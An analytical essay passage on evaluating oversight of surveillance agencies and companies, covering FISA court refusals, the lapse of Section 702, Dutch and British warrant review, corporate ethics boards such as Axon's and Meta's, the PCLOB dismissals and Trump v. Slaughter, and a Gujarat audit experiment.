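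This is a reason to black out passages, but ODNI's own practice shows that it doesn't require withholding whole rulings. The office said it was releasing the legal analysis in the 2025 opinion because that part was unclassified. It also let the public read about the FBI's drop-down menu, a detail that would be of little use to a terrorist abroad. It is hard to see why disclosing the court's objections a year later to similar tools would be so much more dangerous that every page must stay secret.

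Even when a ruling can't be safely redacted, the public can still get a summary of it. Feinstein, who would later defend the phone records program, agreed in a Senate debate in December 2012 that the court's opinions should be public where possible and summarized where they could not be released. By February 2013 she and three other senators had written to the court to ask for summaries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions* (2013). Congress put a version of this into the 2015 law. The Director of National Intelligence can withhold an opinion to protect national security, but must then publish an unclassified summary of the court's interpretation. There has been no such summary of the March ruling.

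ODNI says its reviewers also make sure nobody uses redactions to hide violations of the law or to spare an agency embarrassment. The reviewers may well try to prevent this, but the office consults the FBI, the NSA and the CIA about what to black out, and in this case those are the agencies whose tools the judge reportedly criticized.

A publication rule is worth checking in cases where the institution would rather stay silent. The things to look for are a fixed deadline and someone outside the institution who can publish when it passes. The FISA court's rulings have such a deadline. The Senate committee could start its own procedure for releasing classified material over the president's objection, but so far its leaders have only sent a letter.

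## Check who can say no

When the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the March 2026 ruling, they set a date but had no way to enforce it. Many overseers are in that position, and their official descriptions don't always make it obvious. A body that "reviews" an institution's plans may hold any of these powers:

- Advising means telling the institution what it ought to do. The institution can listen politely and carry on.
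- Delaying means making the institution wait. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent.
- Forbidding means that the plan is dead unless the institution changes it or wins an appeal.

The power to delay and the power to forbid both count as a veto, and a delay can be as effective as a ban when timing matters. If an agency wants to bug a meeting on Tuesday, permission that comes on Wednesday is useless, but a program that has run for ten years can wait another month. The best evidence of which power an overseer has is a case where it objected and the institution still wanted to go ahead.

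### Two refusals in 2025

In January 2025 the FISA court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The law requires evidence about the target. It also requires probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each facility or place the government wants to monitor, such as a phone line. According to ODNI (2025), the judge appointed an amicus because the case raised new legal questions, then ruled that the FBI had not met the second requirement.

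Outsiders can't tell how much the FBI lost, because the technique is still secret. The refusal does not appear in the Justice Department's yearly count, perhaps because the judge ruled on a draft.

The February refusal concerned surveillance of the international drug trade. In 2024 Congress had widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in drugs such as opioids and cocaine, and the government then asked for a new Section 702 certification to collect messages about it. According to ODNI (2025), the court found the plan generally lawful but objected to the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching the messages and handling information about Americans. Under FISA, information about a foreigner need only relate to the United States' ability to protect itself against a threat, but information about an American must be necessary to that ability. The two agencies'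 rules did not include the higher standard for Americans.

Suppose the NSA is monitoring a drug supplier abroad and picks up emails to a cousin in Ohio. Many might relate to the drug trade in some way, but few would be necessary to protect anyone from it. After the court refused the certification, the government wrote the stricter standard, necessity, into both agencies' rules and resubmitted it. The court approved it on 9 April, 48 days after the refusal.

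This was a real but modest constraint. The government got its program seven weeks late, with better protection for Americans on paper. Later audits will have to check whether analysts apply the word "necessary" strictly. The dispute reached beyond drugs, because the court also appointed amici to advise on how the government's reading of the law would affect that year's renewal of the main program, according to ODNI.

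### Dutch and British judges of spying requests

The Netherlands and Britain both require independent approval for many kinds of spying after a minister or senior official has agreed. The Dutch body is the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), a small review board that includes a technical expert. In Britain, approval comes from judicial commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges and work with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

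| | FISA court | Dutch TIB | British judicial commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency start first in an emergency? | Yes, but it must apply within seven days | Yes, and TIB reviews the case as soon as possible | Yes, and a commissioner rules within three working days |
| Can the agency appeal a refusal? | Yes, to the Court of Review | Yes, to the Council of State in cases under a 2024 law | Usually, to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
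| Recent refusals | 3 full and 15 partial, out of 257 drafts in 2025 | 159 out of 4,445 requests in 2024 | Few in 2023 |

TIB (2025) counted 4,445 rulings in 2024. According to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*, that was over 30% more than the year before, and the board found 159 of the requests (3.6%) unlawful. In most of these cases, the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose.

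TIB explains that its binding review comes after the responsible minister has given permission, so its 3.6% refusal rate, which may look low, covers only requests a minister had already approved. The board refused 159 of them. This is better evidence of constraint than most approval statistics, because it shows what the institution would have done without the overseer. The agencies may not have abandoned all 159 operations, since they can come back with narrower requests.

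The British figures are harder to use. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorizations in 2023 across all powers and few refusals by the commissioners, as in previous years. Dividing the refusals by 360,000 would not give a meaningful refusal rate, because most of that total concerns records of who contacted whom, which officials usually approve without a judge. The commissioners' system also covers far more than spy agencies. Starmer (2025), reporting to Parliament as prime minister, put the number of public authorities it authorizes and inspects at over 600. The inspections matter because they can find misconduct that nobody could have seen in the original request.

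Agencies in both countries have complained that prior approval slows them down. The two Dutch services said their 2017 surveillance law hindered them (TIB, 2025). Parliament responded with a Temporary Act for investigations of countries that run hacking operations against the Netherlands. The act, in force since July 2024, moves some checks from before an operation to during it, when a separate oversight committee can order the services to stop. It also lets the services appeal.

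British agencies objected to needing a commissioner's approval for each collection of data that was already public or nearly so. A 2024 law lets commissioners approve whole categories of such data. The agencies can then usually add new collections to those categories themselves.

These complaints are decent evidence that the vetoes work, since an agency has little reason to lobby parliament to get rid of an overseer it can ignore. The complaints may also be justified. An agency chasing hackers who change servers every few days could easily lose them while it waits for a ruling, and emergency procedures help only if the agency can foresee that it will need them.

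But the Dutch services should be able to show what harm the delays did, at least to people with clearances, and there is little evidence so far. The Eerste Kamer's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025) sets out the review of the new law that ministers sent parliament in December 2025. In a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, members of parliament noted that there was still no conclusive answer on whether the law had achieved its aim. D66 members asked why the minister was optimistic anyway, since they could not find that conclusion in either oversight body's findings.

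### Congress said no and collection continued

Congress has an unusually strong veto over Section 702 because the law expires unless both chambers vote to renew it. In June 2026 they failed to agree. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a three-year extension without a warrant rule for Americans' messages had shown signs of progress until President Trump picked Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte was a housing official known for using his position to attack the president's perceived enemies, and Democrats refused to renew the law while he was the choice. In the Brennan Center's *Beyond Pulte, Congress Cannot Renew Spy Law Without Reforms* (2026), Goitein argues that the bill was already in trouble because Republican leaders would not allow a vote on warrants.

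The agencies kept collecting after the lapse because a clause that Congress wrote in 2008 keeps existing orders in force. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) describes a precedent from 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey a directive after an earlier surveillance law had expired and the FISA court ordered it to comply. A company that refused now would risk fines of $250,000 a day or more.

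So the lapse has had little direct effect on surveillance and has mainly affected the bargaining over the law. In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore it, and one Republican senator hoped to attach it to the yearly defense bill. That was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Wyden told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

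The veto will start to affect surveillance when the court's order expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be in March 2027. The agencies could hardly get separate orders for almost 350,000 targets from a court that received 257 draft applications for individual surveillance in 2025, so they would have to drop most of these targets or monitor them some other way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees have already urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in a letter of 6 June, to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap.

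A veto with nine months' notice can still be real, because without the grace period Congress might never have dared to use it. Few legislators would let a spying law expire if collection stopped immediately and they might be blamed for an attack soon after. The delay makes refusal politically possible, but it also gives the agencies nine months to get it reversed.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

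Companies rarely give an ethics council anything like this power. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts on policing, privacy and technology. The board could only advise, but it had an early success in June 2019, when it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. The board objected partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

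The company later asked the board about arming police drones with Tasers. For more than a year, the board discussed a small trial in which officers could use a drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun, and in May 2022 it voted eight to four against even that. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked on the safeguards it would need, and they had started writing a public report.

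On 24 May a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would be stationed inside schools and other buildings and linked to live camera networks. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected, and board members had urged the company not to announce it.

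Nine members resigned. In a statement, they objected to the drones, the constant surveillance the plan would require, and the company's decision to bypass its own board. On 5 June, as news of the resignations was coming out, Smith said Axon was pausing the project.

The board's advice didn't stop the announcement, but the public row that followed stopped the work for a while. It's hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because many other people were appalled by the idea of armed drones in schools. But the resignations gave reporters a simple story, and they kept Axon from pointing to its ethics board when it defended the plan.

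Even the 2019 success was temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that checked faces against a watch list. Axon described the test as early research, and face recognition had improved since 2019. The company may well have had good reasons to change its mind, but the old board's recommendation gave nobody the power to make it wait or explain the change first.

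### A council that never met and reviewers who could look

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. The company announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year to discuss topics such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. One academic withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

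The council never met, so it never constrained Google. The employees had no formal oversight role, but they got Google to change its plans. Google could do without the council, but it depended on the employees' work and could not easily replace them.

DeepMind Health made a much more serious attempt at oversight. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, was building an app called Streams to warn hospital staff about patients with kidney injuries. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert. They could question staff, inspect contracts and security, spend a budget on outside experts and publish an annual report. They used these powers, for example by hiring a security firm to look for weaknesses in DeepMind's systems.

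Few corporate councils have done better on access and publication. But the main finding against the project came from Britain's data protection regulator, which ruled in July 2017 that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers had arrived after the original deal and had no power to cancel it.

In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could remain independent of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Five months later, Google announced it was taking over the Streams team. DeepMind said the panel had been designed for a British operation and was unlikely to suit a global one, and the arrangement ended. The reviewers had publicly raised the right issue in good time, but Google had the power to decide it.

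### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given its Oversight Board a real veto over a small part of its business. If the board rules that a post on Facebook or Instagram must come down or go back up, Meta has to comply, normally within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can decline but must answer publicly, normally within 60 days.

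In January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up as newsworthy. In June, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Only the order was binding, and Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. The accounts mattered much more to Hun Sen than a single video because they gave him access to millions of followers.

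The board takes up a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals, so most of its possible influence lies in its recommendations. By late 2025 it had made more than 300, and by the board's count Meta had carried out or reported progress on about three quarters of them. That is impressive for advice, and some of the changes, such as clearer explanations of why Meta had removed a post, probably helped a lot of users.

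However, this count has the same weakness as a count of court modifications, because a clearer notice counts as much as a change to what people may say. The board's tracking also has a category for recommendations that Meta says it has carried out or was already following, but without publishing proof. A company can therefore score high by accepting the easy suggestions and describing existing work as compliance.

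Meta's Oversight Board had no power to delay the policy changes the company announced in January 2025, which were among its most important decisions about speech since the board began work. Meta said it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, rely on notes written by users instead, and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. The new rules allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill.

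In April the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily," and noted that Meta had not said publicly whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. It asked the company to study them now and to report every six months. It also told Meta to take down three posts connected with anti-immigrant riots in Britain. Meta had to remove the posts, but it kept its new policy. Later that year, Meta asked the board which countries to leave out if it extended user-written notes beyond the United States, but by then it had settled the larger question of whether to replace fact-checkers at home.

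### Resigning instead

An adviser without a veto can still threaten to resign. In March 2004, the Justice Department concluded that part of President Bush's secret surveillance program had no legal basis and refused to approve it. The White House renewed the program anyway. James Comey, then the acting attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, prepared to resign along with several colleagues. Bush backed down within days, and the NSA stopped collecting internet data in bulk until the FISA court authorized it that July.

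Comey and Mueller succeeded partly because they were senior officials inside the government rather than outside overseers. Bush needed them, and in an election year he could hardly have explained why the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had all left in the same week. They also threatened to resign while the decision was still open, so he could keep them by changing his mind.

Most overseers have less to bargain with. Judge James Robertson left the FISA court in December 2005, days after newspapers revealed that the president's program had bypassed it. Associates told reporters that Robertson was protesting, but he gave no public reason at the time, and the program continued. In 2022 Bert Hubert, TIB's technical expert, resigned because he thought the planned Temporary Act would weaken the board's control over hacking and interception. The bill was public, so Hubert could explain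 his objections in detail, but Parliament still passed it.

Overseers who resign also give up their leverage. The nine members who quit Axon's board could embarrass the company only once, and afterward they had no access to its plans. The members most willing to quit are probably the ones an outsider would most want to keep, so their departure may leave a more agreeable board. An overseer who stays after losing an argument may reasonably think she can do more good at the next meeting, but the institution's leaders have little reason to listen to her if they know she will always stay.

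### The case for advisers

There is a reasonable case for a council that can only advise. A company may show half-formed plans to a council that can't block them, rather than sending lawyers to meet it. The council can also advise quickly, because advice needs no formal hearing or appeal, and early enough for the company to change course before it has spent money on a product and promised it to customers.

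Axon's early record supports much of this. The company brought the drone idea to its board long before it had a product, and the board gave its advice on face recognition while Axon could still easily decide against it. DeepMind's reviewers got unusually open access, though they had no power to forbid anything. PCLOB got agencies to disclose more, which shows that advice can work without a veto.

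The argument about speed is weaker. Axon's board spent over a year on a limited drone trial, while the company announced a much bigger plan nine days after the Uvalde shooting. Google's council would have met about once every three months. An advisory body can be fast, but these were mostly slow because their members were busy with other jobs.

The companies were also candid with their boards only while they wanted advice. Axon consulted its board about a cautious version of the drone, then announced an ambitious one over the board's objections. Meta sends its board difficult posts, but it announced its largest policy change in years without going through its usual process. That would make sense if companies value advice most when they are undecided, and treat a council as just another source of delay once executives have made up their minds or see a political or commercial opening.

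Letting the council briefly delay decisions would fix part of this without turning it into a second management. A company could agree in a binding contract to wait 60 days and publish its reasons before going ahead with anything its council objects to, except in real emergencies. Axon could still have chosen to build the drone, but its board would have had time to finish the public report, and customers, employees and parents of schoolchildren could have read the objections before Smith made the announcement.

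## Check who appoints, pays and removes the overseer

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of PCLOB's four members, and the board could no longer start a new review. Its legal powers are the same in December 2026 as they were in December 2024.

An overseer's other powers all depend on who controls her job. Access is worth little if she expects to be dismissed over what she finds, and the institution can get around her veto if it can replace her. Outsiders can count dismissals, but not the reports that overseers soften to stay in office, so the rules on who can remove them may be the best evidence available.

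### The board inside the White House

Congress first created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 as part of the White House, with members the president could remove at will. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned. He told Congress that independent oversight "simply was not possible" while the White House treated members as its own staff, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

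A month after his testimony, Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency, with the fixed terms and party limit it has today, and deleted the words saying that members served at the president's pleasure. But it did not state that the president needs a reason to dismiss a member, and the later lawsuit was largely about that omission.

### Dismissal by email

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official named Trent Morse emailed the board's three Democrats. He asked them to resign within two days and gave no reason. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, and Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer, kept working until 27 January, when they were locked out of their accounts. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's official order, Morse replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action."

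The third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was due to leave on 29 January anyway. Her departure would have left Felten, LeBlanc and the only Republican, Beth Williams. The board needed three members for a quorum, so firing just one of them would have stopped it from acting.

A board without a quorum can't open or close projects, although its staff can continue work that members have already approved, as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* explains. The government argued in court that the board still had significant authority because staff and individual members could publish reports. Felten and LeBlanc replied that they had been working on a study of Section 702, which without them would probably not be ready before Congress voted on renewing the law.

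Both sides were partly right. The staff did publish a report on Section 702 in April 2026, while Congress was debating. But the board had no majority to endorse recommendations, whereas in 2023 a majority had endorsed nineteen. Congress does use such recommendations. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), filed for eleven legislators, says that almost half of the 2023 report's recommendations went into the 2024 law. That count is generous, since the brief's own table lists ten out of 26 and marks some of those as partial, but it is still a good record for advice.

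### The lawsuit

Felten and LeBlanc sued in February 2025, and their case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA's searches of phone records in 2009. On 21 May he ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. He accepted that the statute contains no express limit on removal but inferred one from the 2007 redesign. Without that limit, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee."

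On 1 July a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The panel said that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit the president's removal power. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, and PCLOB only analyzes and advises. The members' argument about the lost quorum failed because the Supreme Court had recently sided with the government despite similar arguments about other agencies.

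On 18 July, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*), and the two sides then argued the appeal itself. The Justice Department said it was implausible that Congress would rewrite the statute so thoroughly and leave a limit on removal to be inferred (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). The dismissed members pointed to their fixed, staggered terms and to Congress's deletion of the words that had members serving at the president's pleasure (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)).

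Walton seems to have the better account of what Congress wanted. It would be strange for Congress to free the board from White House editing but let the White House fire anyone who wrote something it disliked. But the government's point about the text is hard to rebut, because Congress had been writing explicit removal limits into other agencies' statutes since at least 1914.

In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal at another agency (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, but the appeal was apparently still undecided on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the members.

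A win would now achieve less than it would have in 2025. Felten's time on the board would have ended by January 2026, so the court could in practice restore only LeBlanc, whose term lasts until January 2028. Even with Williams, the board would then have two members, one short of a quorum, unless the president nominated another and the Senate confirmed them.

### The inspectors general

Federal inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own agencies. Their statute requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about seventeen of them by email without giving either.

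Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give Congress the notice and dismiss them again a month later. Such a notice rule gives Congress time to object, but it doesn't protect an inspector whom the president is determined to remove.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had much stronger protection. Its statute lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

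In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this protection is unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, so officials who carry out the laws are using his power, and he can answer for them only if he can remove them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, all of which Roberts considered executive. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

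The law review article *A President Unbound* identifies this as the "unitary executive" theory and notes that an earlier chief justice had rejected it. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for ordinary civil servants.

The decision directly covers only the FTC. But the president can now probably fire members of dozens of other commissions without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Anyone judging a US oversight body inside the executive branch should assume that the president can dismiss its leaders, whatever its statute says, unless a court has ruled otherwise.

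A purely advisory board still has one decent argument for protecting its members from removal, which is that it doesn't exercise executive power. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries such power, and he cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature." PCLOB has only investigative and informative powers. It doesn't make rules, decide cases or sue anyone, and the legislators' brief describes it as an aid to Congress. But its members would still have to persuade a court that their statute protects them from removal.

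If that argument succeeds, Congress will probably have to choose between giving an overseer inside the executive branch the power to forbid things and protecting its members from being fired by the president. An overseer that can forbid things is probably exercising executive power, so the president could fire its members. One that can only investigate and report might keep its independence.

### The Federal Reserve and other places to put an overseer

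On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that she could stay in office while her case continued. The Court hasn't decided whether the president has sufficient cause to remove her.

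The majority justified the Federal Reserve's exception on the grounds that the country's first two national banks, one of them created by the First Congress, were also largely free of presidential control. No other agency has an exception so far. Future courts may require other agencies to show a similar precedent from the founding era, and a board that reviews electronic surveillance doesn't have an obvious one.

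Courts are the most secure alternative. In January and February 2025, while PCLOB was losing its quorum, the FISA court refused two government requests, and the president couldn't remove its judges because they have lifetime appointments. However, a court mostly rules on what others bring to it and can't look for problems itself, as a board can.

Congress can also use its own staff. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Giving his auditors access to the CIA, from which they were shut out for decades, would create a fairly independent overseer without a new agency. The office couldn't veto CIA actions, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

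Even attaching an office to Congress may not fully protect its head from removal by the president. Trump has tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office inside the Library of Congress. Court orders have kept her in place, but the administration argues that the Cook ruling doesn't entitle her to stay during the appeal (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

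States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the president, not those of governors. A state can give its own commissioners secure terms if its constitution allows, and can let them inspect companies that do business there. It can't give them a right to see classified federal files.

Private oversight bodies depend on contracts and money. A trust pays the members of Meta's Oversight Board, and the trustees may not remove a member for a decision about a post. But the trust's money eventually runs out, and Meta decides whether to add more. Overseers with formal authority can also lose it in practice when the people a company depends on side with its managers, as happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023 after they dismissed its chief executive.

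### Who pays the auditor

Payment can influence an overseer less visibly than dismissal. The evidence for this includes an unusually good experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

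Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants, left about half of them under the old system and changed the rules for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool, instead of the plant, paid each auditor a fixed fee.
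- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Reports under the old system were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Reported readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

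The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters. The researchers had not changed the pollution limits or the penalties, so the plants were apparently reacting to the prospect that the regulator would learn their true emissions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant didn't pay them. This suggests that auditors under the old system already knew how to measure pollution. It also means that an auditor's good reputation is weak evidence of honest reporting if the audited company can replace them next year.

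### From chimneys to secret files

The researchers changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't show how much each one mattered. Random assignment might have little effect without the repeat checks, or the repeat checks might produce most of the effect by themselves.

Overseeing a secret institution differs from auditing a factory in at least three ways. First, a second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again, but no instrument measures whether the FBI needed to read someone's email. Second, Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, while few people understand both surveillance law and the NSA's equipment. Many of them gained that knowledge at the agencies and may hope to work there again, and choosing among them at random doesn't remove those ties. Third, Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant, even shut it down, once it had an accurate reading, while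 an accurate report on a spy agency may go to a committee that does nothing.

The parts of the design that don't need many experts should transfer better. Central payment works with a single auditor. Repeat checks do too, if a second team picks a random sample of files and reviews them without seeing the first team's conclusions. The Justice Department's inspector general did something close to this with the 29 FBI applications and found problems that the bureau's own reviewers had missed.

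Gujarat's exact numbers probably won't carry over to a secretive institution, but it seems reasonable to expect more truthful reports. Better conduct is less certain because it depends on somebody acting on those reports.

### Someone has to be able to fire the watchdog

One serious democratic objection to protecting overseers is that an official who can't be fired may answer to nobody. She could be lazy or partisan, or obstruct a program that voters chose, and outsiders who can't see the files would hardly know. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that when one elected president is responsible for everyone below him, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." He added that agencies shielded from the president often end up obeying Congress instead.

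This argument works best when voters can see what the government is doing. They couldn't blame any president for the bulk collection of phone records while it was secret. If the president can dismiss the people whose job is to report on such programs, voters may learn of them only through a leak. The argument is also weaker against advisers. A president can ignore PCLOB's advice, so an elected official still makes the decision. It is much stronger against an overseer who can veto an elected official's decision.

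Most designs try to keep some democratic control while denying it to the people under review:

| Overseer | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court judge | Chief Justice, from sitting federal judges | Up to 7 years | Congress, by impeachment as a judge | The courts' budget |
| PCLOB member | President, with Senate approval | 6 years | President, at least while the appeals court's order stands | Yearly vote of Congress |
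| Head of the Government Accountability Office | President, with Senate approval, after a congressional commission suggests names | 15 years | Congress | Yearly vote of Congress |
| Federal Reserve governor | President, with Senate approval | 14 years | President, for cause | The bank's own income |
| British Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister | 3 years, renewable | Mainly both houses of Parliament | The Home Office |

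Fixed terms let elected officials choose overseers without letting each new government replace them all at once. They work better when staggered and fairly long. A short renewable term, like the British commissioner's, gives an overseer a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Dividing appointments among several people or bodies makes it harder for one person to pick only friends.

Allowing removal only for stated cause most directly answers the democratic objection, because an overseer can then be dismissed for taking bribes or not coming to work, but not for writing an unwelcome report. This protection depends on a hearing and a court that can keep the overseer in office during the dispute. Trump tried to remove Cook without the hearing the law required, but the courts kept her in office while she challenged the removal. LeBlanc won his case in May 2025 but lost his position again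 within six weeks.

A guaranteed budget protects an overseer less than it seems to if the president controls the person who spends it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its new acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment. The British arrangement has a different weakness, since the Home Office funds the commissioner whose judges review the Home Secretary's warrants.

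The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way for Congress to restrain commissions after *Slaughter*, because a commission with too few members can't act. That may be sensible for a regulator that a president wants to use aggressively, but it is the wrong rule for a watchdog that a president would prefer to keep quiet, because he can disable it without firing anyone. PCLOB had already spent several years without a quorum before 2025. Its members can stay for at most a year after their terms end, so a president can empty the seats by nominating nobody. Letting members serve until the Senate confirms a successor would make that much harder.

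## Combine the checks into a verdict

Strong access doesn't make up for weak tenure, as PCLOB's loss of its quorum showed, so it matters which combinations of features tend to go with constraint.

### Twenty-three cases side by side

The table scores the bodies and episodes described so far. "Partly" covers anything weak, late or incomplete. For access, it usually means the institution supplies the papers and the overseer can ask for more. A dash means there is too little evidence for a score. The scores reflect what each overseer was formally able to do at the time, because scoring access by outcomes would make the argument circular.

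| Body or episode | Access | Adversarial counsel | Publication | Veto | Tenure | Observed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court, individual applications, 2025 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some: intervened in 39% of drafts |
| FISA court, phone records, 2006–08 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Little: the main safeguard never worked |
| FISA court, phone records, 2009 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Clear: most searches needed a judge's approval |
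| FISA court, internet collection, 2011 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Clear: stricter rules, shorter storage |
| FISA court, FBI searches, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little: a new reporting duty |
| FISA court, Carter Page, 2016–17 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| FISA court, FBI record-keeping, 2018–19 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Clear: the FBI rewrote its procedures |
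| FISA court, two refusals, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear: one technique refused, one program narrowed |
| FISA court, filter ruling, 2026 | Partly | – | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown: the ruling is secret |
| Gang of Four, warrantless surveillance, 2003 | No | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Senate committee, Clapper's answer, 2013 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Senate committee, interrogation study | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Some: too late for the program, but led to a law |
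| Congress, lapse of Section 702, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | None yet: collection continues |
| PCLOB, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Some: more disclosure, pressure on the phone program |
| PCLOB since January 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Little |
| Justice Department inspector general, 2019–21 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Some: the FBI tightened its procedures |
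| Dutch TIB, 2024 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | – | Clear: 159 requests refused |
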